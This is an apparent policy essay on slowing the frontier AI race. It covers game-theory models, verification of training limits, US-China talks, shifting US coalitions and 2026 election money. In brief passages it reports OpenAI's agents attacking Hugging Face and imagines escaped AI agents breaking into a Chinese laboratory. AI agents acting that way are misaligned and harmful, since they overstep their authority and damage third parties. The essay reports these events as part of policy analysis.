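Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that care only about profit and would both lose all future profits in a disaster. A firm does best to stop once the risk of continuing exceeds the proportional gain. For example, it should stop if another month of development would raise its profits by 2% but carry a 3% chance of disaster. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that point, because the first to stop knows the other will then want to stop too. If each is slow to learn that the other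 has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes.

Trust matters too, since a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. Both firms always race when trust is low, but when it is moderate they may either stop at once or race to the end. Somewhat faster news of whether a rival has stopped can hurt, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. This problem disappears once the news is fast enough.

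What rivals learn about each other therefore matters. Knowing how capable a rival is can make a race more dangerous, but finding out quickly that the rival has stopped usually makes the race easier to end. An evaluator embedded in a company could confirm that it had not started a training run, and could do so without revealing how good the company's models were.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than capabilities can, and the danger begins when the best model gets ahead of it. If safety research moves at half the top speed of capabilities and the best model is three months of full-speed progress ahead, the firms have to pause for 3/0.5 = 6 months so that safety research can catch up, then continue at half speed. The firms race when the risk is low, pace themselves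 in this way when it is high, and can do either in between. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest models for a while, as companies do today.

In this model, the firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, and the leader may have to wait for it. American companies might tolerate that among themselves, but Amodei wants nearly the opposite between countries. The Indian Express reports that he hopes to widen the American lead over the next three to five years, so that both governments have more room to negotiate limits later. Those negotiations may come too late if progress keeps doubling its pace.

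The firms in both models also ignore any harm to the public, so even firms that cooperated perfectly would probably stop later than the public would want.

### Agreements between companies

Under US antitrust law, good intentions are a poor defence for competitors who agree to hold back products. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American car makers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding because, the association said, it would lead to unsafe work.

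A company can still slow down alone, and companies can probably share ways of testing models with little legal risk. A joint promise to wait 60 days before using a new model is legally riskier without an exemption like the one Hammond proposes. The law may be the easiest obstacle to remove, but only a government that wanted the slowdown would do so.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a different kind of promise, which OpenAI makes in its Charter. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with the project and start helping it. That would leave fewer teams in the race, as Armstrong and colleagues recommend. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, and regulators might object to the two leading companies joining forces.

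### Checking a limit on training

A government that agrees to limit training needs to know whether the other side is complying. There are three main ways to check, and each misses some violations.

| Method | What inspectors learn | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registration | Who owns each advanced chip, and where it is | Chips sold before the register began, smuggled chips, and chips a country secretly makes for itself |
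| Data-centre inspection | Whether a site has the declared chips, and how much power it uses | Small or hidden sites, and what the chips are computing |
| Monitoring of compute | Whether many chips are working on one large training run | Runs split across several sites, training that resembles ordinary use, and better algorithms |

Developers now often train a model by having it attempt a task many times and learn from the scores. From outside, these attempts look much like a model answering customers.

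Large training runs are the easiest to detect. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so finishing a run of 10²⁶ operations in a month would take about 100,000 chips and well over 100 megawatts of power. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would take only 1,000 chips to finish in a month, and those could fit in an ordinary warehouse. With 16 chips it would take about five years, which helps explain why the draft calls for monitoring any larger cluster.

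Amodei's most ambitious idea for an agreement with China, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, would be harder to check than a limit on training. A company could break it just by letting researchers use a model too early, and the evidence would be in its own records. Evaluators inside the company could read those records, but it is hard to imagine either government letting the other country's evaluators work inside its laboratories.

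He would start with narrower agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. These are easier because neither country has to give up much speed, and outsiders can partly check the ban by questioning released models. Better verification tools would make more kinds of agreement possible. The Institute for Progress wants the US government to speed up work on them, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*.

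### Missiles and microbes

Clark compares a verified slowdown to nuclear arms control. The comparison works for AI hardware, which is scarce and hard to hide, as missiles were. Although neither trusted the other, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to freeze their numbers of missile launchers because each could count the other's silos by satellite.

That agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, so both countries fitted more warheads to their missiles and their arsenals grew. Similarly, a limit on chips would not stop developers from improving their algorithms. The agreement also came 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, and it did not cause companies to lose customers, as a limit on AI could.

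One encouraging case comes from biology. In 1974 a group of prominent scientists asked their colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, replaced the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. This approach closely resembles pacing with safety cases. But the field was small and depended on public grants, and hardly anyone was making money from it yet.

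An AI treaty could be broken in secret, as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was. The convention banned an entire class of weapons but provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Frontier AI training is easier to detect than a germ laboratory but harder to detect than a missile silo, so a treaty might hold for the largest training runs and fail for smaller ones.

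### Threats of sabotage

A country that cannot get a treaty might threaten its rivals instead. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, others would sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks at first and with strikes on its data centres as a last resort.

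The threat of sabotage could restrain even a government that sees no danger of losing control. In the first row of the two-player table, racing alone is worth 7.8. Suppose the rival has a 50% chance of wrecking the project, and a wrecked project is as bad as losing the race (−10). Racing alone is then worth 0.5 × 7.8 − 0.5 × 10 = −1.1, so each side does better to stop if the other stops.

The scheme also answers an objection from the commentator Hunter Ash, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Ash argues that AI has no equivalent of mutually assured destruction, because a country that has lost the race cannot retaliate by building its own superintelligence. Under the scheme, a country would instead sabotage its rival before the race was over.

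There are strong objections to this threat, though. It works only if a country can tell that its rival is getting close to AGI, which again requires verification. Progress may come from better algorithms, which bombing can't destroy. Nobody knows which training run would be enough to trigger an attack, and a government might not believe that its rival would start a war over one. The threat would also give developers a reason to hide their machines or spread them out, which would make any later treaty harder to verify.

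Another danger is mistaking who is behind an attack. In July, Hugging Face did not at first know who had attacked it. If escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory, the Chinese government might take it for deliberate sabotage and respond accordingly.

### China's position

China officially supports international rules for AI. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, China called for AI to stay under human control, but also opposed using technological monopolies to hold other countries back. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Xi Jinping called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In November he told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against safety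 risks and keep AI always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

None of these statements proposes a limit on how fast companies train models, although they sound like the control-first position. China's domestic rules don't limit training speed either. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow rules on content and data, and services that could sway public opinion also need a security assessment. The rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public.

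Alberto reports that when the state-run Global Times rejected Amodei's call for pacing, it also accused him of trying to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" and to exclude China from governing AI. Although the accusation is not a government negotiating position, it repeats the 2023 initiative's complaint about monopolies and suggests that China would resist any slowdown that kept it permanently in second place.

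Scientists find it easier to agree. The steering committee of Casper and Mindermann's report on AI safety research, *Singapore Consensus 2026*, includes Bengio and Russell as well as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, two of China's best-known experts on AI and its governance. The members took part as individuals, so the report does not bind their governments.

### The US-China talks

The US and Chinese governments held one round of official talks on AI risk in Geneva in 2024. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to resume them, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Their teams discussed AI again shortly before Xi visited Washington in September, China Daily reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

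After that visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The dialogue's next meeting was due by November. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The summit itself produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

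US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange could be useful even without a slowdown, because governments must agree on how to measure capability before they can agree on a capability threshold.

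Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations to suppress AI. The Chinese account mentioned no specific safety mechanism.

The clearest result was an understanding between Trump and Xi that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it restricts only how armies use AI, so companies can still train whatever systems they like. Bessent also said American laboratories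 had to keep their technological lead.

The two governments do not appear to have held a separate session of the dialogue since. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

Such disputes can easily interrupt talks. The US and Chinese armed forces have met under a 1998 agreement to prevent accidents at sea and in the air, but China suspended the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. A similar 20-month gap in AI talks could last longer than any slowdown the talks had arranged. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

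## How the camps gained and lost allies

What the United States could offer China depends on which Americans want a slowdown, and many of them have changed their minds. Sam Altman asked Congress to license powerful AI models in 2023, called mandatory approval disastrous in 2025, and asked for limits on superintelligence in 2026. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, who agree on little else, now warn about AI from the same stage.

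### Companies founded out of fear

In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By May he had decided that nobody could stop people from developing it, and he emailed Elon Musk that someone other than Google should therefore develop it first. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014. In December 2015 Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit so that it would not have to earn money for investors.

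OpenAI's founders fell out over who would control it, and Musk left in 2018. A year later OpenAI created a for-profit arm because it needed more money for computing than donors would give. Dario Amodei, who led its research, left with several colleagues at the end of 2020, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei writes that they expected a careful company to make the whole industry safer by example, so that the total risk from AI would be lower than if Anthropic did not exist. Nobody can check this, because we can't observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic. Musk founded another AI company, xAI, in 2023.

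Each founder thought AI might be catastrophic and did not trust the existing companies to build it, so people who feared AI created much of the race that some of them now want to slow.

### The letters of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading laboratory paused. Musk, who was setting up xAI at the time, said in July that he would still like a pause but thought it unrealistic, so he would build AI himself.

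In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had signed the first letter, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no demands on their companies, but politicians could no longer dismiss the fear as one only outsiders held.

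Geoffrey Hinton signed it too. He had just left Google so he could speak freely. He had thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away, until recent language models changed his mind.

The pause letter also alienated some of the safety camp's potential allies. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors replied within days that it focused on imaginary future minds and left out people whom AI companies were already harming. Both groups wanted tougher rules for the companies, but they have mostly campaigned separately since.

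### From Bletchley to Paris

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but committed them to little beyond further talks. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set limits on risk and not to develop any model they could not keep within them.

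France hosted the third summit in February 2025 and replaced "Safety" in its name with "Action". President Macron used it to promote €109 billion of investment in French AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign even the mild final declaration, and Amodei called the meeting a missed opportunity.

The change was political. Trump had replaced Biden, and in January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap model that came close to the best American ones. Governments that had worried about AI's dangers began to fear missing out on the technology. New evidence about the dangers doesn't explain this, because an international panel of experts led by Bengio had set out much the same dangers two weeks before the change.

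### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The nonprofit's directors had a duty to humanity rather than to investors, and they could overrule everyone else in the company. They said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

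Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, denied that the board had acted over a specific disagreement about safety, and a law firm that later investigated for OpenAI found that neither safety nor the pace of development was the cause. The employees also had a motive unrelated to either, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many people still took the episode for a fight between caution and speed. Accelerationists, whose e/acc movement was then at its most fashionable in Silicon Valley, cited it as proof that people who worry about AI would destroy a successful company.

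The crisis still changed people's strategies. The former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They argued that if a board with that much power could not overrule a chief executive, governments would have to.

### California's SB 1047

The first big test came in California in February 2024, when Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required any developer that spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. It would also have let the state sue a developer whose carelessness led to a disaster.

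| | For the bill | Against the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng |
| Companies and investors | Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz |
| Employees | More than 100 current and former staff of AI companies | |
| Democrats | Wiener and most of the state legislature | Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren, Governor Gavin Newsom |

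Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill because they feared it would harm open models, since a developer cannot shut down a copy that someone else has downloaded. OpenAI opposed it because it thought the federal government should make such rules. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones used for risky purposes might be just as dangerous.

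Anthropic had written that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In June 2026, Amodei said the company had been cautious because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take. He feared that an early law would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. So Anthropic supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures. California passed one in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. Amodei now considers disclosure insufficient and compares frontier models to aeroplanes, which regulators can ground.

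The vote split Democrats and put employees at odds with their employers. Two years later, far more employees signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, and this time most of their companies did not oppose it.

### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to Trump's budget bill. Technology companies complained about having to follow 50 different sets of rules. But Congress had no national rules to replace the state laws, so the moratorium would have left many areas without any rules.

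The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The opposition was weaker than this margin suggests. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had agreed to a shorter moratorium with its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, but she withdrew from the agreement because she feared that it would still undo laws protecting children and musicians. Without her support the moratorium was certain to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

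Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal regulation overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

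A lawsuit can have an effect before a court rules on it. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker one while the suits were pending. The suits may not have been decisive, because Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had doubted the original law since he signed it.

The administration has also opposed Republicans. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative who used to work at Google, wrote a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

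Congress is now debating what a federal AI law should leave to the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. That month, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at a December debate, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

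Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As written, it would stop states from adding their own duties for developers on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a floor instead, so that states could set stricter ones. If federal law hypothetically gave companies 30 days to report an incident, Utah could require a report within 15. A floor is harder to apply when a state law is stricter than the federal one in some ways and looser in others.

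### The companies change course

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. According to Axios, this alarmed the Trump administration so much that it began to act as a gatekeeper for new models. In June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause.

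OpenAI changed its position after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI, and that OpenAI had helped write the employees' letter, although he did not sign it. When Amodei called for pacing in September, Altman agreed and said it had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, The Indian Express reported.

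Some employees went further than their employers. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger stayed at the company, apparently drawing a different conclusion from much the same fear.

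Meta was the last to change its position, and its change was the least clear. In November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people could hardly keep control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement. He added that Mark Zuckerberg wanted all laboratories, including Meta's, to use most of their computing power to serve customers, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. This idea resembles the AI Futures Project's compute rule. But Will Fithian, the Berkeley statistician, pointed out in Common Dreams that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that the government should require it to.

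### Sanders, Bannon and an archbishop

On 15 September the Future of Life Institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, where Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other. The other speakers included Blackburn, Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, Texas Republican Chip Roy, the head of a teachers' union, and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, according to Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*.

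They all fear that a few companies will make decisions that belong to other people. Sanders calls the owners oligarchs because of their wealth, and Bannon does so because they are taking over powers that he thinks belong to the nation. Religious leaders tend to talk about human dignity. Pope Leo XIV has said he chose his name partly because an earlier Leo addressed the industrial revolution, and AI poses a similar challenge to workers. Two parents at the assembly described the chatbot conversations their children had before killing themselves. Unlike many of the researchers, these people don't need to believe in superintelligence to want the companies restrained.

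Sanders and Bannon propose very different remedies. Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence, while Bannon thinks legislation would take too long and wants Trump to act by executive order (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*). Their positions on China are nearly opposite. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon would "quarantine" China from the whole American AI industry before turning to rules at home (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Xi would have little reason to sign a treaty with the United States during such a quarantine.

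They also disagree about labour and speech. Sanders wants new data centres to create union jobs, but a small-government conservative like Roy is unlikely to vote for that. On speech, many progressives want laws like Colorado's original one, against AI systems that discriminate, whereas Trump objected in his order that Colorado's law might force models to give false answers. Blackburn worries that technology companies silence conservatives.

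Open models would also split the alliance if it ever had to write a law. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power might welcome a powerful model that anyone can download. Hinton considers releasing the largest models extremely dangerous, because nobody can take them back. An open American model would also give China the "free ride off American technology" that Bannon wants to deny it.

These differences matter much less in the fight against federal preemption of state laws. If states stay free to legislate, Tennessee can protect singers' voices, Utah can protect children and California can regulate frontier models without the allies agreeing on a common policy. To ban superintelligence, they would have to agree on one national policy, and probably on one policy on China. The alliance is therefore better at stopping federal bills than it would be at passing one.

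### The case for one rulebook

The other side also brings together people with different aims. Investors want start-ups to grow without 50 sets of state rules, the administration wants to beat China, chip makers want to sell chips, and some Democrats want the jobs and tax revenue. A single light federal standard suits all of them, and the investors' campaign network supports candidates of both parties who favour one. Gage notes that in November the network backed Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who won his race.

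The industry's economic case relies heavily on one estimate. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, calculates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Roughly $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from companies adopting AI faster. As Broadband Breakfast observes, the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. It also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them.

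Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group, makes a more modest argument that is easier to accept. Some state laws require a website to verify its users' ages while limiting the personal data it may collect to do so. A small company might leave such a state. But a federal law could resolve these conflicts without stopping states from requiring safety tests of the few companies that train frontier models.

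This coalition is most divided over chip sales to China, which Trump has allowed and many Republicans in Congress want to stop. In November 2026, a Republican committee chairman released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May, although none had shipped by then. The same month, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive during a scandal over suspected Chinese espionage, and the board reinstated him after Trump lobbied it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both now support adding chip restrictions to the defence bill.

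The coalition has also lost people to pacing. Dean Ball helped write Trump's AI Action Plan in 2025. A year later he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI and had signed the employees' letter. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Architect Turns on Trump to Team Up With Bernie* reported that Johnson still opposes a moratorium but said in September that Congress would "potentially" need to impose guardrails, while Trump was still dismissing the warnings as a "SICK conspiracy".

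### Seven records

Some people who now support a slowdown did not previously oppose one. Hinton and Zuckerberg have changed their views considerably since the 2010s, but Bannon mainly has different allies now.

| | Earlier | Latest, in 2026 | What changed, and the reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 2015: superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity. May 2023: license powerful models. May 2025: mandatory approval would be "disastrous" | July: AI may need pacing. November: limits on superintelligence | Returned to an early fear. He cites the Hugging Face attack and the need for people to stay in control |
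| Musk | 2014: AI is like "summoning the demon". March 2023: signs the pause letter. August 2024: supports SB 1047 | September: endorses Amodei's call for pacing | His stated fear has hardly changed, but he now runs an AI company. He says a pause was unrealistic |
| Amodei | 2023: does not sign the pause letter. 2025: supports disclosure laws | June: binding rules. September: slow down | Wants much stronger rules. He cites AI's growing role in its own development and the attack |
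| Hinton | Before 2023: superhuman AI is decades away | November: Congress has "maybe a year" to act | Moved his forecast much closer, because of what language models could do |
| Sanders | 2025: AI threatens jobs and enriches oligarchs | September: ban superintelligence | Added loss of control to his economic case. He cites scientists such as Hinton |
| Bannon | 2025: opposes the moratorium on state laws and signs the Statement on Superintelligence | September: wants executive action and a quarantine of China | Joined Sanders in public. He says the companies have admitted lying about the dangers |
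| Zuckerberg and Wang | 2017: Zuckerberg calls doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible" | November: Wang warns of losing control | Meta now accepts the danger. Wang cites rapid progress in coding, hacking and agents |

Altman admits that his latest position is "not a natural" one for him, according to NDTV Profit, though it is fairly close to what he wrote in 2015.

### Evidence, money and votes

People who change their minds about AI usually say that evidence persuaded them, while their critics suspect they did it for money or votes. Looking at what each person stood to lose, and what had happened just before the change, helps in judging these explanations.

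Evidence explains Hinton's shift best. He gave up his position at Google, and he was neither protecting a company nor running for office. That explanation also fits Coxon, who left Anthropic two months before it went public. But people can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. After the summer's events, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", arguing that nothing else would matter if China got ahead.

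Commercial interest seems the better explanation for Altman's change of position between 2023 and 2025. AI had not become safer in those two years, but OpenAI had many more competitors and needed far more money, and a licence would have delayed its products. A new president who disliked regulation had also taken office, so Altman may partly have been trying to please the new government.

Companies don't always lobby for what their leaders ask for, which is a second sign of commercial interest. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accuses technology companies of paying lobbyists to do the opposite of what the companies say. According to Axios, he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

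xAI's suit against Colorado fits its business interests, but Musk's support for SB 1047 doesn't obviously fit them, because the bill would have covered xAI. He might have hoped that the bill would hurt OpenAI more, but he had been asking for AI regulation long before he had his own AI company.

Trahan's change looks motivated by electoral advantage. Democrats won both houses in an election in which more than half of voters told pollsters that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Sixteen days later, she proposed letting stricter state laws stand. But the election also changed what she could get. She needed Republican votes in July but will not need them in the House in January, so she may have preferred a floor all along. Obernolte has not agreed to her new version, and she may go ahead without him.

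Fiefia's case is clearer in one respect, because he wrote his bill before anyone knew how voters would react. The White House opposed the bill, but in June he beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Defying the White House on AI did not ruin him, though the result doesn't show that AI won him the seat. Sanders had little to gain electorally, since he does not face voters again until 2030.

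The three explanations are nearly impossible to separate for Amodei's November essay. In the four weeks before the essay appeared, Democrats won Congress, METR reported that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, and Anthropic went public. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) links the essay to the Democratic wave and notes that the company had repeatedly warned investors it would have to balance safety with commercial interests. Amodei would have asked for a law that month whether he was sincerely responding to the evidence or trying to influence a law he thought was coming anyway.

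Amodei's September essay is better evidence of his motives, because Trump opposed new rules and Republicans still controlled Congress. He is therefore less likely to have written it for electoral reasons, though he may have expected the Democrats to win. He may also have had a commercial motive, since Anthropic was already preparing to go public and a reputation for caution might have appealed to some customers and recruits.

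## Voters, campaign money and elections

Most Americans want the government to regulate AI, and a smaller majority don't want anyone to build superintelligence yet. But hardly any voters choose a candidate mainly because of AI. In 2026 politicians therefore had to guess how much they would lose by ignoring the issue, and AI companies, investors and their critics spent tens of millions of dollars to influence that guess.

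### What people want

Americans worry more about too little regulation than about too much. In a survey of 5,410 adults that the Pew Research Center published in 2025, 58% were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, a figure quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Only 21% were more concerned that it would go too far. Other pollsters asked about particular limits:

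| Who asked whom | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 3,128 US adults, spring 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 | Don't develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or don't develop it at all | 64% |
| YouGov for ControlAI, 2,344 British adults, January 2025 | Make developers prove that their systems are safe before release | 87% |
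| The same British adults | Outlaw AI that is smarter than humans | 60% |

Support falls as the limits get stricter. The British poll shows this best, because the same people answered both questions. The 64% in the American poll includes both people who want superhuman AI later and people who never want it, so it overstates support for a permanent ban. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI also campaign for the restrictions they asked about, and they influenced the wording of the questions.

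None of these questions mentioned China or delayed medical treatments. Gallup did tell respondents that AI might develop more slowly, and only 9% preferred faster development. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that two-thirds of Americans across the political spectrum think AI is moving too fast. They could hold that view and still oppose a law that slows only American companies.

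Republican and Democratic voters differ much less than their leaders do. In another Pew survey from 2025, about half of each group were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and about a tenth were more excited than concerned, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million*. Americans are unusually worried by international standards. When Pew asked the same question in 25 countries that year, the median share who were mainly concerned was 34%, and in South Korea it was 16%.

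### How much they care

In NBC's exit poll in November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. A month earlier, a New York Times/Siena poll had found that less than 1% considered them the most important issue, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In a recent Gallup poll, AI and data centres ranked 10th of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change.

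These results are compatible because NBC's voters could name several major factors, while the Times poll asked for only one issue. In the NBC poll, more voters named corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war and immigration enforcement than named AI, as the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* acknowledges. A voter who can't afford rent may also care a lot about AI, but she will probably vote on the rent. AI might still decide her vote if both candidates had the same housing policy.

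Democratic candidates ran 659 ads that mentioned data centres in this election cycle, after none between 2020 and 2024, according to a Politico investigation reported by ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026).

### The committees

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, copied a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024. HR NEWS (2026) describes the model as building a very large fund, spending it against candidates who want rules the industry opposes, and supporting friendly candidates in both parties. The ads rarely mention the industry. Leading the Future planned ads on subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity.

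Leading the Future's main committee raised $50.3 million in 2025 and spent $11.0 million, according to its filing with the Federal Election Commission. The group claimed $125 million for its whole network, which includes a nonprofit arm that does not have to name its donors.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to oppose it. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic gave the money on the condition that it not be spent on elections. But having $40 million for public education means the nonprofit can spend more of its other money on campaigns. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to the network's super PAC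 for Democrats, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

The two networks disagree less than their fight suggests. Both accept some guardrails and want to protect children online, according to an article posted by the office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat. They disagree most about whether a federal law should override state laws.

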